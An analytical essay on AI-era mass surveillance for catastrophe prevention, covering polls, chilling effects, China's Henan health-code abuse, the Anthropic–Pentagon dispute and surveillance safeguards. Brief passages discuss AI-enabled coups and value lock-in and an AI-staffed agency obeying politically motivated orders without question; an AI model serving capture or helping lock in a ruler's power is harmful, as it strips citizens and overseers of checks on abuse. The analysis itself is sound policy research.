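People who read about the NSA in 2013 were reacting to news of a system that had never visibly affected them. Constant monitoring of AI chats would have consequences that people know about, since OpenAI bans accounts and a woman in Florida faces a felony charge over something she wrote to Claude. This is a reason to expect a stronger chilling effect than Penney found. But people also get used to being watched, and Preibusch's figures show that their attention can move on quickly. It is unclear from existing studies which effect matters more, because all of the before-and-after evidence comes from a single event.

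The studies give reason to expect that people will do less lawful reading and talking about topics they think a system is watching. If the system looked only for mass-casualty weapons, those topics would be parts of biology, chemistry and computer security. Most users would seldom need these topics, but those who did would include people who develop vaccines and repair software. The average effect could therefore be small even if the effect on these users, where it does the most harm, was large.

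People also sometimes avoid topics that the system isn't looking for. In the ten foreign countries that Marthews and Tucker studied, people cut back on searches that might get them in trouble with a friend, although the NSA had no obvious interest in most of those searches. Even if a company promised to look only for weapons, users might stop mentioning their depression. Clear rules about what the company looks for would probably help, but only if users read and believed them.

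AI companies could measure much of this themselves. OpenAI announced its new measures on violent conversations on 30 October 2026, so it could compare how often users discussed violent or suicidal thoughts before and after that date. A better test would show a random half of users a plain notice about monitoring, then compare how many lawful conversations each half had on each subject. If people in distress stopped confiding in ChatGPT, the company would have to ask them to find out whether they had talked to someone else instead.

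## Would the public accept more surveillance to prevent a catastrophe?

People who stopped searching for sensitive topics in 2013 had never agreed to be monitored, because the NSA's programmes were secret. A government that wanted to prevent mass killing could instead ask the public for consent. Bostrom predicted that after a few great cities had been destroyed, people would probably support his High-tech Panopticon as "an overwhelmingly urgent priority". Without such clear evidence of danger, he wrote, the will to act "may never materialize".

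Terrorists have never destroyed a city, so nobody can test the prediction directly. But Americans were frightened in late 2001, as was most of the world in 2020, and both times researchers asked people what they would give up for safety.

### After 11 September

Davis and Silver surveyed 1,488 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002, and analysed the results in *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). Although 84 per cent were concerned about another attack, nearly 55 per cent were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers at the expense of constitutional protections (Michigan State University, *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security*, 2002).

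Support depended heavily on the measure. While 54 per cent supported a national identity card, 66 per cent opposed government monitoring of telephone and email conversations, and 77 per cent opposed searching even suspected terrorists without a warrant. By then the NSA had secretly begun intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants.

Davis and Silver found that the more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade civil liberties for security, however threatened they felt. In a statistical model of the same data, people who were very worried and always trusted the government were estimated to choose the pro-liberty answer about half the time, compared with about 70 per cent for people with no worry and no trust.

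So fear makes people accept more surveillance mainly if they already trust the authorities. In polls, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government most of the time rose from 30 per cent in March 2001 to about 65 per cent just after the September 11 attacks, but fell back to 49 per cent by December.

In an experiment within the same survey, interviewers asked whether the authorities should be able to detain non-citizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organisation for as long as necessary, then gave each person an argument against their answer. Among supporters, 42 per cent moved towards the liberty side after hearing that innocent people might spend a very long time locked up without charge, and 43 per cent of opponents moved towards the security side after hearing that detention might prevent other crimes. A single poll is therefore weak evidence of settled consent, since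 one counterargument moved about two in five people.

### How long does the support last?

Pollsters have asked for decades whether the average American will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 53 per cent of those with an opinion said yes, and less than a year later 32 per cent did. The Pew Research Center found that 55 per cent said yes just after 11 September 2001 and 40 per cent in 2011.

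Question wording can affect poll results as much as a decade of changing opinion. AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) reports that in July 2011, 64 per cent thought it was sometimes necessary for the government to sacrifice some rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, 24 points more than Pew found that year with a different question. "Sometimes" and "some rights" are easy to agree to, whereas Pew's question implied that ordinary people would lose something. By 2023, agreement with the AP-NORC wording had fallen to about half, and less than a third of adults supported monitoring internet searches, calls or emails without a warrant, even outside the United States.

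Another poll question was whether people would personally give up some liberties *if that were necessary* to curb terrorism. In April 1995, 57 per cent said they would, as did 58 per cent in August 1996. The bomb at the Atlanta Olympics a few weeks earlier may have kept the second figure up. Still, the contrast suggests that people's willingness to make a necessary sacrifice is fairly steady, while their view of whether it is necessary changes. Bostrom presumes that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would favour much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent region-wide destruction. He is probably right, but the public would first have to believe whoever told them it was necessary.

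### Who is watched, and by whom?

YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 American citizens in June. The share who found it acceptable for the government to monitor a group's online activity was 75 per cent for suspected terrorists, 40 per cent for gun owners, 36 per cent for Muslims, 34 per cent for people who attend protests and 24 per cent for "U.S. citizens". Many respondents therefore accepted monitoring particular groups but not citizens in general, although most gun owners and protesters are citizens.

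The same survey asked when the government may monitor a citizen's text messages. Five per cent said always, 61 per cent said only when the person is under investigation for a crime, and 25 per cent said never. The first two answers roughly correspond to mass and targeted surveillance.

Support also seems to depend on which party is in power. In 2023, under President Biden, AP-NORC found Democrats more willing than Republicans to sacrifice rights to fight terrorism, by 55 to 44 per cent. Under President Trump, YouGov (2025) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to think that collecting Americans' phone and internet data was justified, by 36 to 21 per cent. The questions differ, so the reversal is only suggestive, but it fits Davis and Silver's finding about trust. A monitoring system that lasted 20 years would probably operate under both parties, and many people who accepted it under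 one would distrust it under the other.

YouGov has also asked whether people would sacrifice more personal privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism". The share who said they would was 35 per cent in 2017, 42 per cent in 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026. Fewer than half agreed each time, even though the question presupposes that the sacrifice works, which critics of mass surveillance dispute.

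### What people did in the pandemic

Covid-19 is the closest parallel to Bostrom's scenario, because it killed millions and governments proposed a monitoring tool to almost everyone at once. Contact-tracing apps recorded which phones had been near each other, to alert people who had been exposed to the virus. In spring 2020 the economist Samuel Altmann and colleagues described such an app to about 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. Roughly three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install it.

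Far fewer people used contact-tracing apps than had said they would in surveys. France's first app had about 2.3 million downloads by August 2020, or some 3 per cent of the population. The app for England and Wales had about 16.5 million regular users, or 28 per cent of the population. Comparing these percentages with the survey results is a little unfair, because the surveys covered adults with phones, while the population includes children and people whose phones could not run the app. But even among eligible people with a suitable phone, only about half used the England and Wales app regularly.

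An app of this kind registers a contact only if both people have it. With 28 per cent uptake and random mixing, it would cover about 8 per cent of contacts (0.28 × 0.28). Chris Wymant and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the English and Welsh app prevented hundreds of thousands of infections. Partial uptake helped because most infected people were not trying to avoid the app. It would not help in the same way to find the few people plotting a catastrophe, who would be among the first to decline. Voluntary participation could therefore never supply what Bostrom wants, and a majority would have to agree to compel everyone else.

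Compulsion raised participation in Singapore's TraceTogether contact-tracing scheme. About half the population had joined by the autumn of 2020. The government then announced that people would need to use it to enter many public places, and by early January 2021 nearly 80 per cent had joined. Many had signed up after the government assured them that the data was for contact tracing only, but that month a minister disclosed that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

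Surveys on emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic show the same pattern as after 2001. Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*. Many were willing to give up rights for better public health, especially if they were worried about their own health, and new information could change their minds. Overall willingness declined as the pandemic went on and then levelled off.

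People may care more about who runs a surveillance system than about its technical privacy protections. In a British experiment, Laszlo Horvath and colleagues showed people pairs of imaginary tracing apps and asked which they would install. People preferred a central system run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one that would have kept more of the data on their phones. Reminding them of data breaches made no significant difference. Designers of privacy-preserving surveillance might therefore win more public support by having a trusted body run the system than by using cryptography. That would help in an emergency, but it would be dangerous if the trust were misplaced.

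### Monitoring AI

Polls about AI in 2026 covered different parts of monitoring, and at first their results seem to conflict. Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) includes a question put to 4,005 Canadians a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey that Morning Consult conducted for the think tank in February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic for limiting military and surveillance uses of its models. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) covers what AI tools should be allowed to do.

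| Proposition | Poll | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies like OpenAI should have to report users who discuss illegal topics | Angus Reid Institute, Canada, March | 77%, including 32% "even if it's potentially illegal" | 9% |
| AI tools should not be allowed to give instructions for making weapons | YouGov, United States, April | 76% | 7% |
| AI-powered mass surveillance is necessary for safety, not too dangerous | ITIF, United States, February | 30% | 54% |
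| Technology companies should put helping the government fight terrorism and crime before their customers' privacy | YouGov, United States, June | 20% | 62% |

The difference may be partly national, and it is partly due to timing, since eight people had just died in Tumbler Ridge. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Futurism reported an angry reaction online, though people who post complaints are not a representative sample.

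The question's wording probably matters more. The Canadian question was about reporting and did not mention that a company must first scan everyone's conversations to find anything to report. It also referred to users discussing "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics", although discussing a crime is often legal. The largest group, 45 per cent, wanted reports only if the activity *was* illegal. That rule might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because writing a violent fantasy is often legal.

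Support for the broader duty ranged from 17 per cent among men under 35 to 46 per cent among women aged 55 and over. Older people probably use chatbots less, so some of the strongest support for reporting may come from people who would rarely be scanned.

The public broadly supports barring chatbots from giving weapons instructions, but this doesn't show that people would accept surveillance, since a model can refuse a request without anyone learning who made it.

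Identity checks are popular when they protect children. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,454 Canadians in late 2025, in which 74 to 80 per cent supported each of several safeguards for young chatbot users, including age verification and limits on data collection. Age verification can conflict with limits on data collection, because a company may have to collect information about every adult user to establish who is a child. The survey did not ask about identity checks to prevent terrorism.

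Most Americans want limits on government access. In ITIF's survey, 46 per cent said the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant. Two polls for advocacy groups in March also found support for limits. Demand Progress (2026) found that 66 per cent of likely voters opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. Morning Consult (2026), polling for Americans for Responsible Innovation, also found 66 per cent in favour of military safeguards, but the question combined domestic mass surveillance with fully autonomous weapons, so the result doesn't show how many people objected to the surveillance.

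The public has little trust in either the government or companies, the two groups that might run such surveillance. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly.

### Cameras on the street

Bostrom also described how total surveillance could arrive without a shock. Collecting and analysing information might become easier and more convenient until only "one more turn of the screw" remained. In that case, nobody would ask the public to approve the whole system.

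Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to American police forces, which can share their records with other forces, so a camera that a town bought to find stolen cars can become part of a national search system. Some residents objected once they understood this. In 2025 Austin let its contract lapse, and Evanston, near Chicago, ended its contract after a state audit found that federal border officers had been given access to Illinois data.

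These campaigns show that people can withdraw consent locally, but the campaigners may not speak for everyone. CivicScience (2026), a market-research firm, found that among American adults with an opinion, 43 per cent supported cancelling such contracts over privacy concerns. More, 52 per cent, wanted the police to give a case number for every search. A case number ties a search to a particular investigation, so this preference resembles the one for warrants.

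### What would count as consent?

The evidence supports part of Bostrom's prediction. Most people reject monitoring of everyone in calm times, and fear raises support for surveillance. But even a few months after the 11 September attacks, most Americans opposed monitoring phone calls and emails, so the wide support he expects for the Panopticon depends on a much larger disaster having a much larger effect. It might, since the loss of several cities would kill far more people than the nearly 3,000 who died in those attacks. But such a disaster might also destroy trust in the government that failed to prevent it, and without that trust, fear seems to raise support for surveillance very little.

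There seems to be no published poll on a monitoring system on Bostrom's scale as a way to prevent mass death. In the closest one, the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 Americans whether they favoured government cameras in every household to reduce domestic violence, abuse and other illegal activity. Fourteen per cent were in favour and 75 per cent were opposed. Support was 29 per cent among people under 30 and 6 per cent among those over 45. Cato could not tell whether young people will change their minds as they age or whether attitudes are shifting permanently.

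A better survey would tell people how likely an attack was, how many plotters the system would miss and how many innocent people it would investigate, and would vary those figures at random. It would then ask the same people the same questions a year later. Support that lasted would be much better grounds for a permanent system than support measured in the week after an attack.

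## Could a prevention system be turned into a tool of lasting repression?

A public that agreed to permanent monitoring would be trusting future officials. Those officials could misuse the system in several ways, some much harder to undo than others.

Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. It can be open, lawful and even popular, as when a parliament votes for it. Capture happens when people take control of the system to gain or keep power, as when a president uses plot-detection software to follow the opposition. Lock-in is a political situation that has become practically impossible to reverse. A country can recover from capture if the ruler loses an election, a war or the support of the army. Under lock-in, these events would either not happen or make no difference.

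Function creep is well documented and capture has many precedents, but nobody has observed permanent lock-in, so arguments about it are more speculative.

### Red codes in Henan

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese authorities gave each person a health code on their phone, typically green, yellow or red. A red code could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home.

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province froze online withdrawals. According to Fortune (2022), hundreds of people protested outside the provincial office of the banking regulator in late May to demand the return of tens of billions of yuan. In June, depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their health codes had turned red, although they said they had followed the local epidemic rules. An employee on the city's hotline blamed a database error.

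Officials assigned the red codes deliberately. On 22 June the city's anti-corruption authority announced that it had punished five people. Sixth Tone reported that two of them had decided on the red codes "without authorization" and ordered the other three to carry out the decision. Those three included the head of the Communist Party office responsible for preventing unrest and an employee of the city's Big Data Bureau. Zhang's *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* reports that at least one of the five lost their job and that more than 1,000 people were affected. The Star's *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) puts the number affected in the thousands. Even China Daily, a state newspaper, called the officials' conduct an abuse of power in *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*.

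The punishments came within about two weeks, which suggests that even an authoritarian state may correct local abuses that embarrass it. But on 8 July, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors had received red codes, many of which turned green as soon as the depositors called the hotline. Two days later depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities then announced they would start repaying the smaller deposits.

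The officials in Henan needed only a list of depositors and a way to change the codes, without having to predict who would protest. A system for preventing biological attacks that could block a suspect's travel or freeze their bank account would give officials the same power over anyone they chose to list. A system that could only alert an investigator would be harder to misuse in this way, but it would also be slower to stop a real attacker.

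### What surveillance does for autocrats

Two studies of China have measured what digital surveillance does for a government that wants to stay in power.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of government contracts for facial recognition with data on local unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and that places that had bought more later had less unrest. To test whether these links were causal, they used changes in the weather, which affects whether people protest. Companies that won the contracts also developed more new software, including commercial products. They concluded that the government's spending on control and the industry's progress may reinforce each other.

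In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu studied the spread of digital surveillance among Chinese counties. In counties where it arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. In Xu's theory, a dictator who can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by paying for public services. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

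Xu's result is particularly worrying for a narrow system because it suggests that surveillance can harm people the police never arrest, by giving the government less reason to please them. But neither study shows that surveillance turns a democracy into a dictatorship, because both concern a country where one party already controlled the courts, the police and the press.

### False alarms and missed threats

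*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026) is more sceptical about what AI can do for dictators. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who become angry, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

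Better software would not remove it, they argue, because dissidents, like plotters, are so rare that most people flagged would be innocent. They add that citizens learn to avoid whatever the software looks for, and that local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. They call the result threshold whiplash and cite China's Covid controls as an example. Officials enforced rigid rules for nearly three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and Beijing abruptly dropped most of the rules in December.

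Their other example is Iran, which installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. Women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The government survived by shooting protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Critics who doubt that mass surveillance can stop plotters might seem to contradict themselves when they also fear its use for repression, since software that can't find poisoners would presumably fail to find dissidents too.

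Repression can succeed with much less accuracy than prevention. Suppose monitoring has a 30 per cent chance of detecting any one person. A lone poisoner has a 70 per cent chance of escaping, and a single escape may be enough for a disaster. If ten people organise an opposition movement, the chance that all of them escape is only about 3 per cent (0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.03), and the police can use whoever they catch to find the others. False alarms also do less harm to a dictator than to an elected government, and some may even be useful because they frighten people.

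Anastasopoulos and Lian accept part of this. They say AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, and that people who believe the system sees everything will censor themselves. But they think people lose this fear once they have watched the system fail. Their evidence is strongest for sudden mass protest, which surveillance did not stop in either country. It is weaker for the slower work of building a party or a trade union, which the arrests of activists that Xu describes would prevent.

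### Fewer watchers, and more obedient ones

Past dictatorships needed many people to watch the rest. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by an OpenAI employee, says that about one per cent of East Germans were informants, in addition to the Stasi's full-time staff. The Soviet KGB went through repeated purges to keep its staff loyal.

A rough calculation shows how much AI could change this. Suppose a country of 60 million people produces 10,000 words of speech and writing per person each day, or 600 billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take five million full-time staff. If an AI model could do it for 10 cents per million tokens, the 600 billion words, or roughly 780 billion tokens, would cost $78,000 a day, about $28 million a year. Recording and transcribing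 all that speech would probably cost far more, but the government would no longer need millions of readers.

Ball points out that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed it doesn't work as intended. He quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who says people still enjoy their liberties because of "the good fortune of incompetence". If that is right, objections based on surveillance's failures get weaker every year, while objections based on its potential for abuse get stronger.

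Loyalty may matter even more than numbers. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces were armed and ready but did not fire. Officials can also leak documents, as Snowden did, or work slowly. The OpenAI employee imagines a tax agency staffed by AI whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. AI staff would not leak the order or refuse it. Even a well-intentioned model might not realise that the names were chosen for political reasons, because it sees only its own task, whereas a human auditor also follows the news.

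This argument is incomplete because somebody still has to make the arrests. In Iran the government relied on armed men, including foreign militias, who could have refused. The employee replies that the state already has a monopoly on violence and needs no new machines. That is true only as long as police and soldiers obey, and AI surveillance would help a ruler identify those who might not.

Anyone who captured a system built to prevent catastrophes would take over data already collected and software already paid for, and so could skip the years of construction that Bostrom describes. His standby system would make this even easier, since most of its powers would be ready to be switched on.

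### Could a tyranny become permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the classic argument in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China relaxed after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to continue in the same way. People in these countries could also see that life was better elsewhere.

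Caplan thought that technology might remove these weaknesses. Better surveillance would expose disloyal officials before they rose to the top, and longer lives would postpone the succession. A world government would remove foreign enemies and foreign examples. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. This is a personal judgement that he did not derive from data.

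Later writers have applied the argument to AI. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets its instructions differently. An institution run by software could avoid this by keeping exact copies of its goals, checking them against one another and correcting errors. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group might gain the power to lock in its values by using AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every coup has needed until now.

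This argument applies to catastrophe prevention because prevention has to be worldwide. Bostrom allows that one superpower could impose it, which would leave no foreign rivals of the kind that Caplan says helped bring down earlier tyrannies.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI could make repression last indefinitely. Every government that claimed to be eternal has either fallen or is too young to judge, and the most rigid example, North Korea, has lasted less than 80 years. Members of a ruling group fight one another, and each would want to control the AI. A ruler would also have to trust AI systems, which developers cannot yet fully align with their intentions. If the AI misunderstood its goals, error correction would preserve the misunderstanding. Finnveden and colleagues describe what AI far more capable than today's would make possible, and do not forecast that anyone will do it.

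These doubts make permanent lock-in seem less likely, but they give little reassurance about a tyranny that lasts 60 or 80 years, which most people who lived under it would not see end.

### Who decides what AI may be used for?

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department showed how a government may treat a company that refuses to let it use AI for domestic surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

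American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law did not address this. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

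Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and noted that this is illegal. The disagreement was therefore about who decides. A department that answers to elected politicians can reasonably object to a company vetoing its operations. But "lawful" is a weak limit, because federal agencies can lawfully buy bulk data that reveal a great deal about individuals.

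The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one supply chain designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of AI models shutting down during military operations. The judges wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

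On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin was still open in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them.

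OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The OpenAI employee writes that the agreement rules out domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of commercially available data about Americans, and that for now OpenAI will not work with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. The agreement does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. The employee also thinks it is too early to declare victory, because the result will depend on safeguards OpenAI has yet to build.

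*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The foundation argues that the government should not punish companies for refusing to take part in mass surveillance, but that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on such refusals either. The second point seems right whichever side wins the case, since a company's policy or owners can change.

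According to Lin's order, Anthropic can't see directly how the defence department uses Claude. The military version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and its ban on mass surveillance was only a contractual promise. Anthropic can find a user in Florida who threatens a sheriff's office, but it could not have found an official who used Claude to track protesters. Provider monitoring that exempts the state cannot detect capture, so oversight bodies would have to do that.

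### Comparing the two dangers

Anyone who accepts that catastrophe and tyranny are both possible has to compare them. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the numbers here are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 per cent and mass surveillance would cut it to 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that in any year there is a 0.3 per cent chance that somebody captures the system and sets up a permanent tyranny. Over 50 years:

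- Chance of catastrophe without surveillance: 1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 22 per cent
- Chance of catastrophe with surveillance: 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 5 per cent
- Chance of permanent tyranny with surveillance: 1 − 0.997<sup>50</sup> ≈ 14 per cent

Surveillance lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 17.3 percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by 13.9 points. It therefore does more harm than good if permanent tyranny is more than about 1.24 times as bad as the catastrophe (17.3 ÷ 13.9). This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

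| Assumption changed | Catastrophe risk avoided (points) | Tyranny risk added (points) | Break-even figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 13.9 | 1.24 |
| Annual chance of capture is 0.1% | 17.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Annual chance of capture is 1% | 17.3 | 39.5 | 0.44 |
| Only one capture in ten becomes permanent | 17.3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Surveillance cuts the annual catastrophe risk only to 0.33% | 6.8 | 13.9 | 0.49 |
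| Annual catastrophe risk is 0.1%, and surveillance cuts it to 0.02% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 0.28 |
| Other measures have cut the risk to 0.3%, and surveillance cuts it to 0.06% | 11.0 | 13.9 | 0.79 |

A lower figure weakens the case for surveillance. At 0.28, a permanent tyranny would need to be only about 28% as bad as the catastrophe to make surveillance the worse choice. The row for temporary captures omits the harm they do while they last, so it makes surveillance look better than it is.

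The starting assumptions also favour surveillance. If the uncertainty spans a factor of 1,000, Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning implies that police would have to catch about 99.6 per cent of plotters to cut the risk by four-fifths. Catching 90 per cent would leave the risk at 0.33 per cent a year, as in the fifth row, where surveillance is the worse option even if permanent tyranny is only half as bad as the catastrophe.

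How bad tyranny is by comparison depends on the catastrophe. Survivors could rebuild after devastation on the scale of Bostrom's threshold, perhaps within a century, whereas a permanent tyranny would harm every later generation. Someone who cares about those generations might call tyranny ten or a hundred times as bad, and then only the most favourable row, if any, supports surveillance. But many people would prefer a future under tyranny to extinction, which puts the ratio below one and makes surveillance look much better. The case for total surveillance is therefore strongest against threats that could kill everyone, and on current evidence AI has not put such threats within reach of small groups.

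Defenders can reasonably object that the calculation assumes a world without surveillance would be free of tyranny. A devastated world might also turn authoritarian, since frightened survivors might accept the mass imprisonment or hastily built surveillance that Bostrom warns of. If a quarter of catastrophes led to permanent tyranny, the break-even figure in the starting case would rise from 1.24 to 1.8, and if half did, to 3.3. If more than about 81 per cent did, surveillance would be the better choice however bad tyranny was, because it would prevent more tyrannies than it caused.

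A share that high seems unlikely. The Second World War left West Germany and Japan democracies and much of Eastern Europe under dictatorship. A ruined world would probably also have several rival governments and less money for cameras and data centres, which would make any tyranny harder to extend worldwide and to keep in place. But a devastated country with a working AI industry could be different, and there is no precedent for one.

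## Which safeguards could keep such a system to its purpose?

The chance that somebody captures a monitoring system depends partly on the rules around it. In the invented figures comparing catastrophe with tyranny, lowering that chance made surveillance much easier to justify, so the case for it depends heavily on whether safeguards work.

Suppose a law required AI companies to scan conversations for signs that someone is preparing a mass-casualty weapon, and to pass a few cases to the government. De Mello Barreto lists possible limits for such a law. Software would look only for indicators fixed in advance, and companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk. They would delete what they collected after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. The police could use the data only to prevent catastrophes, even if they came across another crime. An independent board would watch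 for use of the system beyond its original purpose, and people could sue if officials mishandled their data. Other common proposals are to give the law an expiry date, publish statistics, and keep the people who run the system separate from the police.

| Safeguard | Failure it should prevent | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory list of threats | Officials extend the search to ordinary crime or protest | The legislature, by lengthening the list |
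| Ban on other uses of the data | Police use it to prosecute unrelated offences | The legislature, by adding exceptions, or agencies, by reading them broadly |
| Warrant before identification | Officials look up people they dislike | Judges who approve everything, or agencies that buy similar data instead |
| Deletion deadlines | A later government searches old conversations | Companies that keep copies, or courts that order them to |
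| Expiry date | An emergency power becomes permanent | The legislature, by renewing it without debate |
| Separation of operators from police | Investigators search freely for their own cases | The executive, by giving police direct access |
| Outside audit | Abuse goes unnoticed | Whoever appoints, pays or dismisses the auditors |
| Public statistics | The system grows without public knowledge | The agency that decides what to count |
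| Redress | Innocent people bear the cost of false alarms | A government that keeps its flags secret, so that nobody knows to complain |

In the example of a billion users and 100 plotters, a genuine warrant requirement would make police wait for the third review. After the second, only about one flagged person in 107 was a plotter. American judges have never reduced "probable cause", the usual standard for a warrant, to a number, but one in 107 surely falls short of it. After the third review, nearly half of those still flagged were plotters. Reviewers would need some way to check a person's job or purchases without learning who the person was.

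Deletion deadlines are weaker than they look, because a court can override them. In 2025 a federal court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The ban on other uses has the most serious drawback. A reviewer looking for pathogens might find a plan for a school shooting, and hardly anyone would want the reviewer to withhold it. An exception for imminent threats to life seems unavoidable, but it has to be the only one, because people could also make a sympathetic case for exceptions covering drugs, fraud or illegal immigration.

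### The secret court and the FBI

Section 702, under which the NSA found Zazi, is a good test because it had most of these safeguards. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side, approved the rules once a year. The law also had an expiry date and limits on purpose, and statistics on its use were published. But when Americans write to a foreign target, their messages end up in the database, and the FBI can search it for those Americans by name without a warrant.

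In an opinion released in 2023, the court described FBI violations as "persistent and widespread" but approved the programme for another year. An analyst had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and staff had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. The court knew about the violations mainly because Justice Department lawyers had checked samples of the searches and reported what they found.

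The most effective reform was a change to the FBI's software. Until 2021, an agent's search for a name included the Section 702 data unless the agent opted out. The FBI then made agents opt in and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022, and have stayed below 10,000 a year since 2024. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from a single investigation of hackers, but even without them the first drop was about ninefold. The FBI could reverse a software setting much more quietly than Congress could repeal a law, and in 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval rules into the statute.

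CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that Congress made 56 changes that year, and that supporters and critics can't agree on what the search figures show. The same law widened the programme's purposes by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and allowing searches to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The NSA had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, nearly four times as many as in 2013. The reforms reduced improper searches but did not cap the programme's size.

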